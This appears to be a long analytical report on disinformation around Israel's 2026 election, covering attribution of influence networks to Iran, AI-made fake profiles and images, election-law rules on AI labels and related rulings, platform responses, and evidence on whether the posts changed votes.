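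Articles can differ in how confidently they attribute an operation to Iran. In late 2025, Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* reported FakeReporter's conclusion that an Iranian operator had created and run the Facebook fan group for Naama Lazimi. Five days before the election, Guterzon (2026), in *מיליונים נחשפו לתכנים המסיתים שלה*, described a fake profile called Miriam Kozak, which had also run a Facebook group supporting Lazimi, but called its operator "entirely foreign" and only possibly Iranian. These may have been two different groups. If they were the same group, either FakeReporter had become less sure about Iran or one of the articles misreported FakeReporter's level of confidence.

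### How investigators work out who runs a network

Investigators have to establish whether the accounts are connected, where the operators are, and whom they work for. Most clues help show whether accounts are connected, but very few help show whom the operators work for.

Technical traces are usually the best place to start. Every login comes from an internet address, many accounts need a phone number, and websites with the same owner often share a server or visitor-counting code. In 2025 the newspaper Haaretz exposed a set of Facebook pages, including a copy of a popular Israeli cooking group, "Mothers Cook Together". Levaton's *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media* reports that private investigators traced the accounts behind them to foreign phone numbers and earlier influence operations. That was good evidence of a foreign operator, but researchers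 could not say whether it was China, Russia or Iran. Anyone can rent a foreign number or use software that makes a login appear to come from another country, and one cheap server can host thousands of unrelated customers.

Posting times can reveal when an operator sleeps, and so roughly their time zone. This works badly for Israel because its summer clocks match those of Moscow, Istanbul and Doha, and are only half an hour behind Tehran's. Israel put its clocks back two days before the election, which widened the gap with Tehran to an hour and a half, but two days of posts are too few to show a reliable pattern. Holidays are more useful. An account that posts normally through Yom Kippur but goes quiet for Nowruz, the Persian new year, behaves unlike most Israelis. But many secular Israelis stay online on Yom Kippur, and an operator can schedule posts for any day and hour.

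Researchers can also compare the timing of a network's posts with events. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) studied more than 50 fake profiles on X that urged Iranians to revolt. The network dated from 2023, but almost all its activity came after January 2025, and some of it appeared to be synchronised with Israel's military campaign against Iran. They concluded that an Israeli government entity, or a private subcontractor working closely with one, had most likely run the network. Timing is strong evidence if a network posts about an attack before outsiders could know of it, but weak evidence if it posts afterwards, when anyone could be reacting to the news.

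Language errors used to expose many foreign accounts. Hebrew verbs and adjectives change with the speaker's gender, but Persian has no grammatical gender, so a Persian speaker posing as an Israeli woman might use masculine forms by mistake. Turkish and English speakers can make the same mistake, and so can the many Israelis who grew up speaking another language. Someone trying to frame Iran could also use the wrong forms on purpose.

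Reused images are stronger evidence that an identity is false than of who is behind it. If a Tel Aviv teacher's profile uses a photo of a dentist in Brazil, the profile is fake, and if ten profiles use photos from the same obscure website, one operator probably made them all. The images an account posts are much weaker evidence, because people copy them. Sorting accounts only by the images they posted would have placed the Netanyahu supporters who shared the "Daniel Omer" image in an Iranian network.

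Researchers often link foreign accounts to Iran because they overlap with a network already linked to it. The new accounts may use the same wording, follow the same profiles, or be old accounts under new names. In an investigation reported in Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026), Kan News, the news division of Israel's public broadcaster, found that foreign-linked bot networks active on 7 October had returned before the election.

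But a mistake about who ran the old network would lead to the same mistake about the new one. Isnad, for example, uses fake Israeli profiles and became especially active when Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, so it could easily be mistaken for an Iranian operation. *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* (Siman-Tov, 2025) described it as a movement aligned with the Muslim Brotherhood that aims to help Hamas. A lack of overlap doesn't rule out Iran either. An analysis in the newspaper Israel Hayom (2026) warned that Iran deliberately keeps its fake accounts distinct so that they are hard to identify as a single network.

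Several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Suppose half of all foreign networks in Israel are Iranian, and a certain clue appears in 60% of Iranian networks and 20% of the others. A network with that clue has a 75% chance of being Iranian. A second clue of the same strength raises the chance to 90%, and a third to about 96%. These figures assume the clues are independent. Somebody who copied pictures from an Iranian channel probably copied its phrases too, so those two clues together would be worth little more than one.

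Ifrah reported that FakeReporter believes Iranian networks are behind most of the campaigns in Israel. That may well be right, but researchers who start with that belief will lean towards Iran in doubtful cases, and each one they attribute to Iran will make the next look more Iranian.

### Has anybody confirmed the link?

Platforms can see logins, devices and payment details that outside researchers can't, so their confirmation is strong evidence. The closest thing to such confirmation for this election came from TikTok. Walla's *מעורבות איראנית בבחירות?* (2026) reports that the company exposed a network from Iran meant to influence audiences in Israel and the United States. This is good evidence that Iranian operators were targeting Israelis around the election. But every election-day case for which Kahan named a platform was on X or Telegram, and nothing connects TikTok's network to the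 one FakeReporter found.

TikTok also removed more than 45,000 videos before the election, as well as 1,431 accounts that impersonated candidates and elected officials. These figures do not measure Iranian activity, since scammers and pranksters also impersonate politicians.

It is unclear whether Meta, Google or OpenAI found any trace of the election-day network. An AI company could have unusually good evidence if an operator had used its chatbot. For example, a request in Persian for twenty angry posts written as if by a mother from Haifa would be much better evidence than the finished posts.

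Rad noted that the Shin Bet didn't name the countries behind the fake accounts whose removal it announced on 22 October. The agency has informers and intercepted messages that no charity could match, but it rarely publishes them, so outsiders have to trust its claims. Its statement supports the claim that there was foreign interference before the vote, but adds little to the case against Iran in particular.

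The most direct evidence of Iranian intentions comes from unnamed Iranian officials. The Yeshiva World's *Iran Reportedly Targeted Israeli Elections With Cyber Operations* says Britain's Telegraph reported that officials familiar with the operations had acknowledged efforts to recruit operatives and set up cyber teams that could break into election systems. Walla's *דיווח: איראן ניסתה להתערב בבחירות בישראל* (2026) noted that the Telegraph had presented no evidence of any effect on the results. Officials sometimes boast about secret operations to look powerful, and hacking an election computer is different from running fake accounts. If the officials were telling the truth, Iran wanted to interfere, but that doesn't show it was behind any particular post.

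The Iranian government does not seem to have answered FakeReporter's finding. Iranian state media were more interested in another network. Press TV's *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026) reported that hundreds of accounts whose owners claimed to be Iranian had campaigned heavily for the prime minister. The finding came from Haaretz, according to Radio Farda (2026), a Persian-language broadcaster, which said that the accounts had urged Israelis on election day to support Netanyahu. In Press TV's *Fake accounts promoting Pahlavi, Netanyahu part of ‘coordinated political manipulation’* (2026), a researcher named Toossi argued that such operations had been going on for years. (Reza Pahlavi is the exiled son of Iran's last shah and opposes the Islamic Republic.)

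This network is easy to confuse with the one in FakeReporter's report, because "fake Iranian accounts" can mean fake accounts run by Iranians or accounts that only pretend to be Iranian. The accounts in the Haaretz case were the second kind. Nobody has publicly established who ran them, but it would be surprising if Iran's rulers had sponsored accounts that promoted Pahlavi.

The evidence of Iranian interference is stronger over a longer period. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026), the official who audits the government, found a growing number of foreign attempts to influence Israeli opinion, including during elections, "led primarily by Iran". In June 2026, Israel's Diaspora Ministry said the Iranian regime was running dozens of fake accounts that posed as Israelis and as international news sites (Haredim 10, *דוח מיוחד*, 2026).

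These sources are not fully independent. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv, published a report on foreign networks five days before the election. Guterzon's account shows that the report drew partly on FakeReporter's documentation, so INSS and FakeReporter may be relying on the same evidence when they both name Iran.

### Does one campaign in five reach the news?

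FakeReporter's most worrying finding, which Ifrah reported in August, is that nearly a fifth of the foreign campaigns it had identified got some of their material into Israeli media, where it was presented as genuine. FakeReporter had just published its study of foreign networks with the Brandeis Institute, an Israeli research body.

Feuer, who described that study, named Iran, Russia and Qatar as sources of the campaigns and also mentioned Chinese operators. It is unclear how many campaigns the researchers examined or how they decided which country was behind each. Schatz has said FakeReporter exposed more than 50 foreign operations in three years. If the study covered about that many, "nearly a fifth" would be nine or ten.

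The true share of foreign campaigns that reach the media is probably lower, because a campaign that gets into the news is easier to find. Suppose there were 100 campaigns and ten fooled a journalist. If researchers found eight of those ten and 32 of the other 90, they would report that eight of 40 campaigns, or a fifth, had reached the media, when the real share was a tenth. The true share could also be higher than reported if some false reports were never exposed.

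Other evidence also suggests that Israeli newsrooms are easy to fool. In an essay for IWPR, FakeReporter wrote that during the wars with Iran in June 2025 and early 2026, major broadcasters aired old videos, AI-generated clips and, in one case, flight-simulator footage presented as real bombing. It also cited an Israel Internet Association study in which 34% of Israeli fact-checks dealt with claims from mainstream media, compared with 2% worldwide. Some of that gap may come from Israeli fact-checkers' choice of targets, but it is too large to dismiss.

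A false story helps a foreign operator more when it airs on television than when it appears on a fake profile, because viewers trust the broadcaster, other outlets repeat the story, and the original account can disappear unnoticed.

### Accounts that wait for election day

In late 2025, FakeReporter wrote to every member of the Knesset about what it called "sleeper cells", pages and profiles that appear to belong to ordinary supporters of a politician or party. The operators spend months gaining followers and their trust, then abruptly start spreading disinformation on a chosen day.

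The Lazimi fan group was FakeReporter's main example. Many of its Israeli members didn't know that a foreigner ran it. Lazimi asked Meta more than once to remove the group from Facebook, and she also alerted Israel's National Cyber Directorate. The group was still online when Ynetnews reported the warning.

This case supports only part of the warning. It shows that a foreign operator could pose as an Israeli supporter, attract a large following and survive complaints. But the group wasn't dormant, since it regularly posted inflammatory content. Romania offers a better example of a sudden switch. According to Levaton, a network of prayer groups and inspirational pages there became a pro-Russian political campaign on the eve of an election. The "Mothers Cook Together" network looked similar. Its operators also ran pages of blessings and psalms, and they moved followers into WhatsApp groups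 to collect their personal data. Meta removed the pages soon after Haaretz exposed them, so nobody knows whether they would have turned political.

There is no public evidence that dormant accounts became active on 27 October. The infrastructure that FakeReporter linked to Iran could have included such accounts, but that is speculation. An operator might also have good reason to save a dormant account for the arguments after the vote, since using it on election day would expose it.

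### Why support both sides?

Foreign networks in Israel have posed as supporters of rival camps, which would make little sense if they wanted one side to win. The Israel Democracy Institute described two operations exposed in late 2025. One invented Arab Israeli organisations and gained tens of thousands of followers, and the other drew in thousands of conservative Jews through fake religious and lifestyle groups.

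The INSS researchers think the main aim is to damage Israelis' trust in the state, in elections and in other groups of Israelis. They concluded that most of the activity they found was part of a long campaign that used the election as an opportunity, and that changing votes was at most a secondary aim. They compared Iran's efforts with Isnad and Doppelgänger, a Russian operation, and found no sign that the three coordinated in Israel. All three used existing disputes among Israelis, such as who was to blame for 7 October and whether ultra-Orthodox men should serve in the army.

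An operator can make a quarrel worse more easily by posing as people on both sides. A fake left-winger who wishes Netanyahu dead and a fake right-winger who calls for the arrest of judges each give real people on the other side a reason to be furious. Elections suit this tactic especially well because any result will disappoint about half the voters, and an operator who has told both camps that the other one cheats can exploit whichever loses.

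Iran could support both sides without supporting them equally. Feuer wrote that most of the networks in the study attacked the right-wing government, although they also attacked institutions such as the Central Elections Committee and encouraged Israelis to emigrate. David Siman-Tov of INSS, who wrote the analysis of Isnad, told Levaton that Isnad had targeted liberal Israelis during the June 2025 war to increase opposition to the fighting. Iran could easily have the same motive. The finding that most of the networks attacked the government also counts a little against the suspicion that FakeReporter only notices lies that help Netanyahu.

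Some earlier attempts to affect an Israeli election were more direct. Before the 2022 vote, dozens of fake Twitter accounts urged Ben-Gvir to break up his joint list with Religious Zionism, and hundreds of accounts, some writing in Arabic, tried to lower turnout. After the vote, a smaller network spread claims of fraud and tried to organise protests. Levaton did not say which countries were responsible. Citrinowicz wrote in *Iran plans to undermine Israel's upcoming elections* (2025) that Iran had been involved in various influence efforts during the 2022 election.

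### Fluent Hebrew and invented people

Feuer opened his article with Rebecca Elia, a fake Facebook profile of a 34-year-old from Tel Aviv who loved football and hated Netanyahu. The profile listed a school, had hundreds of likes on its posts, and shared 45 friends with Feuer, including journalists and academics.

AI now makes most of such a character very cheap to produce. An image generator supplies a face that no reverse image search will find elsewhere. A language model writes a biography and daily posts in what Ifrah described as "flawless Hebrew", and it can answer other users in context and keep up a political argument. One operator who knows no Hebrew can therefore manage many Israelis at once, each with a slightly different history and temper. (It is unclear how much of Elia was AI-made.)

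The 45 mutual friends were harder to fake, and they were real people. Each of them probably made the next person more willing to accept her friend request. A mutual friend is therefore poor evidence that someone exists, although most people use it as a quick check.

AI also makes attribution harder, because it removes the language errors and stolen photographs that used to help investigators. Investigators have to rely more on technical records, which the platforms hold, and on patterns across many accounts. Models also introduce patterns, such as repeated phrases or a similar rhythm in every reply, but an Israeli campaign that used the same model would show the same patterns.

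Wrongly attributing an account to Iran can hurt a real person. Many Israeli women in their thirties live in Tel Aviv, follow football and hate the government. If researchers mistake one of them for an Iranian, she could lose her account and her reputation, and would find it hard to prove them wrong.

### Foreign and domestic reach

The domestic posts almost certainly received more views on election day than the material FakeReporter linked to Iran. Netanyahu's two posts received most of the views FakeReporter counted. It is unclear whether that count includes the Iran-linked network, but if it does, the network shared the remaining views with the cash truck, the Tarif story and the Bibas material.

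Foreign accounts can still become popular. The X account of Miriam Kozak, an invented person, had more than 20,000 followers, and its posts received millions of views before X removed it in mid-October, after FakeReporter complained. But the anonymous Telegram channel that spread the cash-truck story had about six times as many followers. Netanyahu's Sakhnin post passed two million views within about a day, while the Kozak account's views were spread over its whole existence.

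Iran can also reach Israelis without relying on followers. In September 2024, Iran and Hezbollah sent Israelis about five million text messages with a false emergency order to take shelter, according to Feuer's report on the State Comptroller's findings. There is no report of anything similar on election day.

A foreign source can also be missed in view counts, because when an Israeli influencer copies a picture from an Iranian account into a new post, X credits the views to the influencer. FakeReporter's list could include such a case without anybody knowing. The Telegram channel behind the cash-truck story is anonymous. Its owner could be an Israeli who made up the story, an Israeli who believed someone else's false story, or a foreigner, although nothing published points to Iran.

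## Which rules applied, and what did the authorities and platforms do?

If an image generator made the Sakhnin picture, as FakeReporter concluded, Israeli law probably required a label on it. But the main way to enforce that law was to petition the chairman of the Central Elections Committee. The campaign's best-known AI cases had taken weeks, and there were only hours to act on election day.

### What the 1959 law covers

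Israel's main law on campaigning, the Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law, dates from 1959, when parties relied on posters, loudspeakers and public meetings. Its most useful provision against fakes is section 13, which forbids a party to campaign in a way that interferes unfairly with another party's campaign. The section doesn't mention the internet, AI or even lies, so the chairman of the Central Elections Committee has to decide case by case when a fake counts as unfair interference.

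Section 17B lets people petition the chairman for an order to stop a breach. The chairman for this election was Justice Noam Sohlberg, deputy president of the Supreme Court. Petitioners don't have to be parties or candidates. *תב"כ 16/26* (Sohlberg, 2026), a case from March, dealt with a petition by a lawyer, Shachar Ben Meir, over videos in which Ben-Gvir addressed the public from a police boat or a prison. By early August, the case numbers for this election had reached 87.

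The Knesset extended the law to anonymous online campaigning in 2022. Section 2A1 requires an election advertisement to name whoever ordered it. The rule covers paid content and anything that a candidate, a party-linked body or an active campaign group publishes, but not an ordinary supporter's unpaid post. The anonymous Telegram channel that spread the cash-truck story therefore broke this rule only if somebody paid for the post or ran the channel for a campaign.

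Other election laws are just as outdated. In *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test*, Shwartz Altshuler, a researcher at the Israel Democracy Institute, noted that the electoral corruption section of a separate law still bans using curses, ostracism and amulets to influence voters, and asked what the equivalents would be in 2026.

### Which pictures needed a label?

In the summer of 2026 the Knesset added section 2A2, which requires a disclosure on some AI-made campaign material. Sohlberg issued the detailed rules on 26 July, and they apply to anything first published on or after that date.

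Content must carry a label if someone created it digitally or significantly changed it, and if it shows a person, place, event, document or object in a way that viewers could mistake for an authentic recording. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES* (2026), the committee stressed that many uses of AI need no label. A cartoon of Netanyahu riding a dragon would presumably be exempt, because nobody would mistake it for real footage.

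Ravia and Hammer (2026) describe the disclosure format in *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications*. A campaign can use a sentence or one of two official symbols, one for content that is wholly or mostly synthetic and one for altered content. On a picture, the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's height. A video must show the notice throughout, and an audio clip must have it read aloud at the start and end. The law presumes that anyone who follows the format has met the duty to disclose, but other legal duties still apply, so a properly labelled fake can still be illegal.

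The Sakhnin picture seems to fit both conditions, since it showed a place and an event and looked real enough to accompany a news report. Netanyahu was trying to get his supporters to vote, so it is hard to see his post as anything but campaigning. It is less clear whether the duty covers someone who shares a picture without knowing it is AI-made. The Israel Democracy Institute raised this problem in a June legal opinion on the bill, because the draft applied to any "person who publishes" election propaganda, which could include innocent users. The institute wanted to limit it to candidates, campaign groups and paid content. This narrower version would still cover Netanyahu. He could say he trusted Channel 14, but a prime minister with a campaign staff can check a picture more easily than most people.

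The other domestic stories mostly fall outside the label rule, since none seems to have needed AI. Section 13 might cover some of them. The truck story, for example, was plainly harmful to Ra'am, but a petitioner would have to show that whoever published it was campaigning for another party.

It is less clear what happens to somebody who leaves a label off. The Yeshiva World reported only that a publisher could be in violation of the law. Breaches of the 1959 law are in principle criminal offences punishable by a fine or a short prison sentence, but the campaign's AI cases usually ended in an order to take the material down, sometimes with costs. Likud had to pay 8,500 shekels over the doctored image of Bennett, which is very little for a large party. Eitan Ginzburg, an opposition lawmaker, had proposed a private bill that would have set heavier penalties and made advertisers on social media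 state where their account was located.

### One petition, from complaint to ruling

In June, Smotrich's Religious Zionism party published an AI-made video on his Facebook page. It showed a figure resembling Eisenkot shaking hands with Mahmoud Abbas, the president of the Palestinian Authority, before Mansour Abbas of Ra'am joined them. The scenes looked realistic, and a caption was the only indication that the video had been edited with AI.

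Eisenkot's party, Yashar, petitioned the Central Elections Committee to have the video removed. A machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Political Video Sparks Election Misinformation Dispute in Israel*, dates the dispute to 26 June. Yashar argued that the video showed alliances that never existed and broke the rules on fair campaigning.

Sohlberg ruled on 26 July, about a month later. Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) reported that he found unfair interference, because viewers could wrongly believe that Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas had a political tie. He ordered Smotrich and his party to delete the video from every digital platform they controlled. He also rejected their argument that the caption was enough, because users will often miss such a note given how Facebook displays posts.

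The new label rules came out the same day but did not apply to a video from June. They would have solved the caption problem, because they require a notice to stay on the screen throughout. But the video might still have misled viewers, who could read the word "AI" and conclude that the meeting took place and the party had only tidied up the footage.

Sohlberg had been more optimistic about labels in February, when he ordered Likud to take down its image of Bennett and Yair Lapid with Arab politicians. According to *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a summary by the Israeli law firm S. Horowitz, he thought a clear and visible notice might well have removed the near-certainty that the image would deceive voters. Bennett's side had offered no evidence that the image was made with AI, but Sohlberg ruled that this didn't matter, because it looked authentic and showed something false whether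 it was made with AI or ordinary editing software.

Procedure also delayed that case. Sohlberg dismissed an earlier petition on 29 January because Bennett's side had not given Likud notice, and ruled on the later one on 12 February. He refused to make Likud publish a correction, partly because the petitioners had waited a week and partly because he feared that a correction would spread the false claim again.

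Eisenkot also lost a case. Likud petitioned over AI-made soldiers in a video he published on 10 July (Sohlberg, 2026, *תב"כ 87/26*). On 6 August, Ettinger and Azulay (2026), in *סולברג הורה לאיזנקוט להסיר סרטון עם חיילים שנוצר ב-AI*, reported that Sohlberg had ordered the video's removal. Sohlberg found that the soldiers created a "forbidden link" between a party leader and the army, even though Eisenkot had used them before the ban on using the army in campaign material took effect. Within about six months, Sohlberg had ruled against Likud, Religious Zionism and Yashar, which makes it harder to argue that he favoured one side.

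### Could a petition have worked on election day?

A petition could have produced an order, but probably too late to stop most people from seeing the picture. The Joint List made its accusation in the afternoon, and the polls closed at 10 p.m. It is unclear whether the party also filed a petition.

Suppose Netanyahu had posted the picture at noon and the Joint List had petitioned at three. If Sohlberg had given Likud two hours to answer and taken one hour to decide, his order would have come at six, four hours before the polls closed. If the post had gained views at a steady rate from noon until ten, 60% of them would have come before the order. The actual share would probably have been higher, because posts tend to get most of their views early.

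An order also binds only the people it names. The order against Smotrich covered the platforms that he and his party controlled. A similar order against Netanyahu would have removed his post and any reposts that depended on it, but not the screenshots in private groups or Channel 14's report. The petitioner could also have named the channel and a platform. In 2021, Lapid's party petitioned against both Facebook Israel and the association that had posted a deepfake of him.

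The Joint List would also have needed a new legal argument. In the Bennett and Smotrich cases, a fake showed a rival politician doing something he had not done, so the rival's campaign was the obvious victim. The Sakhnin picture showed an anonymous crowd, so the Joint List would have had to argue that the picture interfered with its campaign by keeping its voters at home. This is plausible, but harder to show than that a handshake never happened.

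A petition under the label rule would have avoided that difficulty, but someone would have had to show within hours that the picture was synthetic. In practice, Sohlberg could have asked Netanyahu's lawyers who took the picture. If they had no answer, ordering a label would have been a modest step.

Authorities and platforms can act faster when a breach is simple. On election day in September 2019, Facebook suspended the chatbot on Netanyahu's page until voting ended because it had broken Israel's rules on publishing polls, a breach that anyone could see without an expert. Decisions about pictures could be similarly fast if the first one were only provisional, such as a temporary label while the chairman examined the evidence. The risk is that a party could use this procedure to get a genuine photograph labelled for the last few hours of voting.

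### What the committee, police and Shin Bet did

The committee publicly denied that anyone was systematically damaging ballot slips, and the count later gave that denial further support. Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026) reported 25,887 invalid votes out of 5,716,665, less than half of one percent and fewer than in 2022, although many more people had voted. It is unclear whether the committee also commented publicly on the Sakhnin picture. Its chairman would have had to judge any petition over the picture, which may have given him a reason to stay quiet.

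The police dealt with networks inside Israel and left foreign ones to the Shin Bet. A police intelligence unit called Matzpen had been watching social media for six months and planned to work until the polls closed. Two days before the vote, the police announced that the unit had gotten two networks removed from X and Facebook. According to Turgeman, the police prioritized stopping harmful activity over finding out who was behind it. They admitted that they caught only a small proportion of it.

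Taking networks down first makes sense two days before an election, because a criminal case could take years. But police officials also said the practice was unlikely to decline much until operators realised they could face heavy fines or prison. Operators who lose some accounts but are never identified have little reason to expect either.

It is also unclear whose networks the police removed. This matters because the police answer to Ben-Gvir's ministry, and FakeReporter had linked a network of fake profiles to his party's campaign. There is no evidence that the police spared that network, but they could have dispelled the suspicion by publishing the names and posts of the accounts they took down.

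The Shin Bet investigation that the committee mentioned when it released the results was about the alleged foreign money, not the posts in FakeReporter's report. The suspicions included payments to political figures and efforts to raise Arab turnout, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet investigation has not found evidence of election bribery, Sohlberg says*. Sohlberg's written order was dated 28 October, the day after the vote, and became public on the 29th.

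Sohlberg gave the order after the head of the Shin Bet, David Zini, showed him classified intelligence. Sohlberg said he could not vouch for the suspicions but had a duty to have them investigated, and that the information had not come from a political body, according to i24NEWS's *‘Serious suspicions,’ election committee chief orders Shin Bet to investigate foreign funding* (2026). Netanyahu, Lapid and Eisenkot all received the main points before the announcement.

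Dean Livne, the committee's acting director general, called that day's press reports about the intelligence "entirely unfounded" but could not say what was true because of the secrecy. He said the investigation did not concern any particular sector of the population, while the press was describing it as an inquiry into Arab turnout. Both accounts could be partly right if the suspicion was about foreign donors and the money was meant for Arab towns.

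On 12 November Sohlberg wrote that the classified information had not yet developed into evidence and might never do so, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Sohlberg: Probe into foreign interference in elections must continue*. Five days later, he announced the finding on bribes and a change of direction. Baruch (2026), in *Shin Bet Chief declares*, reported that the Shin Bet would now concentrate on subversion and foreign influence, which the committee described as "not at the core of the electoral process". This focus could in theory include online networks, but the committee did not say that it did.

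### What the platforms did

It is unclear what X or Telegram did about the posts in FakeReporter's report. They may have labelled or removed some, but nobody seems to have published a list of which ones.

X had already removed fake accounts, such as Miriam Kozak's, after complaints. It could not have removed the most popular posts on the same grounds, because Netanyahu's account is genuine. X would have had to judge the picture itself and rule against a sitting prime minister on election day.

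X usually responds to misleading posts by real people with Community Notes, short corrections that users write. A note appears under a post only after enough users who normally disagree with each other have rated it helpful. This makes it harder for one political camp to annotate everything the other says, but it also makes notes slow, and they may never appear on the most divisive posts, where the two camps rarely agree. A note about the Sakhnin picture would have needed support within a few hours from some people who usually side with Netanyahu. FakeReporter's experts gave their assessment of the picture publicly only the next day.

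TikTok had the most explicit rules. In July it published election guidelines that banned paid political advertising and required labels on realistic AI-made content. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the guidelines did not ban AI, although some headlines had suggested they did. TikTok promised to remove fabricated content that could mislead voters or impersonate politicians. It removed tens of thousands of videos before the vote.

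Meta had been slow to act on the fake Lazimi fan group. But the two networks the police reported were partly on Facebook, so Meta, or at least its staff for Israel, did act on some official requests.

Platforms do not reliably label AI-generated content. The Israel Democracy Institute cited studies in which platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had properly labelled fewer than a third of AI-generated images and videos. If a platform had labelled half of the fakes in a voter's feed, the rest might have looked more trustworthy than they would have with no labels at all, because users would assume that unlabelled pictures had been checked.

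### Was Israel prepared?

In late 2025, State Comptroller Matanyahu Englman told a cyber conference that early findings from an audit showed "significant shortcomings" in how the government dealt with foreign influence online, according to All Israel News' *‘Integrity of next elections is in danger’*. He warned that the dangers included chaos on election day and damage to public trust.

The full report came out in July 2026. According to a Jerusalem Post editorial, it found that as of March, Israel had no comprehensive national policy on foreign digital influence and no authority responsible for coordinating the response. Instead, the Shin Bet monitored foreign networks, the police monitored domestic ones, the State Attorney's cyber department gave advice, and the committee ruled on petitions.

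This division works badly when nobody knows who is behind a post. For example, until someone identified the owner of the cash-truck channel, it was unclear whether the police or the Shin Bet should investigate. A coordinating authority could at least have decided which of them should go first. But it would have needed some independence from the government, because on election day it would have had to judge a post by the prime minister.

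Parts of the system improved during the year. In January the Israel Democracy Institute doubted that the Knesset could still pass a law on AI labels before the election, but it had passed one by late July. The chairman also issued guidelines to go with the law, as the institute had suggested. The institute had asked for a narrower definition too, but seems not to have got one. The bill referred to content made by "digital means", which the institute said could include a document typed in Word, and Sohlberg's rules still use that phrase. The second condition limits the problem, since few people would mistake an ordinary typed leaflet for a recording of an event.

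### Do bans threaten satire?

In January, before there was a law on labels, the institute made a much stricter proposal that Sohlberg treat any AI-generated portrayal of a political rival in campaign material as unfair interference under section 13. Parties could still have made such portrayals of their own leaders, though the institute disliked that too.

This proposal is too broad. It would have outlawed the depiction of Eisenkot as a vote thief in Grand Theft Auto, and probably the clip of opposition leaders pulling off masks, though neither was likely to fool anybody. The Jerusalem Post argued in an editorial that satire, parody and exaggeration are legitimate parts of politics and that the law should forbid only deception. The editorial contrasted an absurd caricature with a fabricated recording meant to convince voters that a candidate said something.

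The best argument for the institute's position is that a clear ban is quick to apply. A campaign would know in advance what it could not do, and a judge on election day would not have to guess what viewers believed. It would also be harder to excuse a fake as a joke. Under a test of deception, a party can publish something just realistic enough to mislead less attentive viewers and then call it satire. But a ban on portraying rivals would not have covered the most viewed fake of election day, which showed no rival.

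Sohlberg's approach falls between the two. He wrote that freedom of political speech does not include a "freedom to fabricate reality", but he also asked whether deception was nearly certain. Under that test, an obvious caricature should be allowed. So should a party's claim that Eisenkot will govern with Mansour Abbas, because voters can judge that prediction for themselves. Smotrich's party could make that claim freely as long as it did not fabricate footage of the two men shaking hands.

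In August, an opinion article on the news site Walla mocked this distinction under a headline that began "The message is allowed, the pixel is forbidden". It complained that the committee had deepfakes, bots and foreign influence to deal with, yet was spending precious hours on whether a cannon visible for a few seconds in the background was a forbidden use of army property. The article argued that only the politicians gained from this. The complaint about time is fair, and the dispute over the AI-made soldiers had a similar flaw, since it was more about the image of the army than about whether anybody believed a falsehood. But defenders of free speech should prefer a rule that limits the picture and leaves the message alone, because a judge can apply it without deciding which political opinions are true.

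Labels are the milder alternative, and the institute's June opinion defended them mainly on the grounds that they forbid no message and no use of AI. It accepted that they have limits. Several studies have found that a label does not necessarily make a message less persuasive, but the institute answered that labels are meant to let voters know what they are looking at, whether or not the label changes their minds. Critics also object that labels vanish when people crop or copy a picture. The institute replied that people can also photograph a printed advertisement without its sponsor's name, and nobody thinks this makes the duty to print the name pointless.

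That second answer is persuasive when a campaign makes a video and publishes it under its own name, but less so for the Sakhnin picture, which may have lost a label before the prime minister shared it.

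## Did the false posts change votes or trust in the result?

There is no good evidence that the posts in FakeReporter's report changed how anyone voted, and any change was probably too small to affect the result. There is a stronger case that they damaged trust, because a large minority of Israelis do not reject the claim that the election was stolen. But Likud itself repeatedly made that claim after the vote, so the election-day posts can account for only part of any loss of trust.

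The posts could have persuaded people to choose a different party, alarmed Netanyahu's supporters into voting, discouraged Arab citizens from voting, or reduced trust in the count. Each effect needs separate evidence, and some can cancel each other out. A picture that brought out 5,000 Likud voters and 5,000 Arab voters angered by it would have raised turnout but left the balance between Netanyahu and everyone else almost unchanged.

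### Why the result can't settle it

View counts measure how often a post was displayed, not what people did after seeing it. The election result looks like more promising evidence of an effect, because it surprised pollsters. In Elman (2026), *״יש ארבעה שחקנים שיצטרכו לעשות חושבים״*, television pollsters tried to explain exit polls that had given Netanyahu's bloc between 50 and 60 seats. Shmuel Rosner of Channel 13 said they had not seen Likud's rise "at any stage", and Zuriel Sharon of i24NEWS was astonished by Arab turnout.

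Both surprises are what one would expect if Netanyahu's alarm had worked on his own voters and backfired among Arab citizens, but also if the polls had been wrong for months. Netanyahu did well compared with the polls, but his bloc lost 15 seats, according to Zman Yisrael's *המנצח היחיד בבחירות האלה הוא התסכול* (2026). Compared with the 64 seats it won in 2022, the loss is 11. These results don't show whether the posts helped or hurt him, because he might have lost either more or fewer seats without them.

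There is no comparison between people who saw the posts and otherwise similar people who didn't. X knows which accounts it showed them to, but Israel doesn't publish who voted, and ballots are secret. A researcher could have shown the Sakhnin picture to a random half of a survey panel on election day and asked everyone afterwards whether they had voted, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Could a picture change somebody's mind?

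Experiments in the United States suggest that a single piece of campaign material rarely changes many votes. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments in which a total of 34,000 Americans watched either a campaign advertisement or something unrelated. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

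That was before convincing AI fakes were common, but AI fakery doesn't seem to make a false story much more persuasive by itself. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented 5,750 Americans with invented scandals about a politician. Some people saw a deepfake video, and others heard or read the same story. Many believed the video, but it was no more credible than the audio or text, and it didn't make viewers dislike the politician more than those did.

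AI can be more persuasive when it argues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for political persuasion, but the chatbot answered each person's objections, unlike the post of the Sakhnin crowd that people scrolled past.

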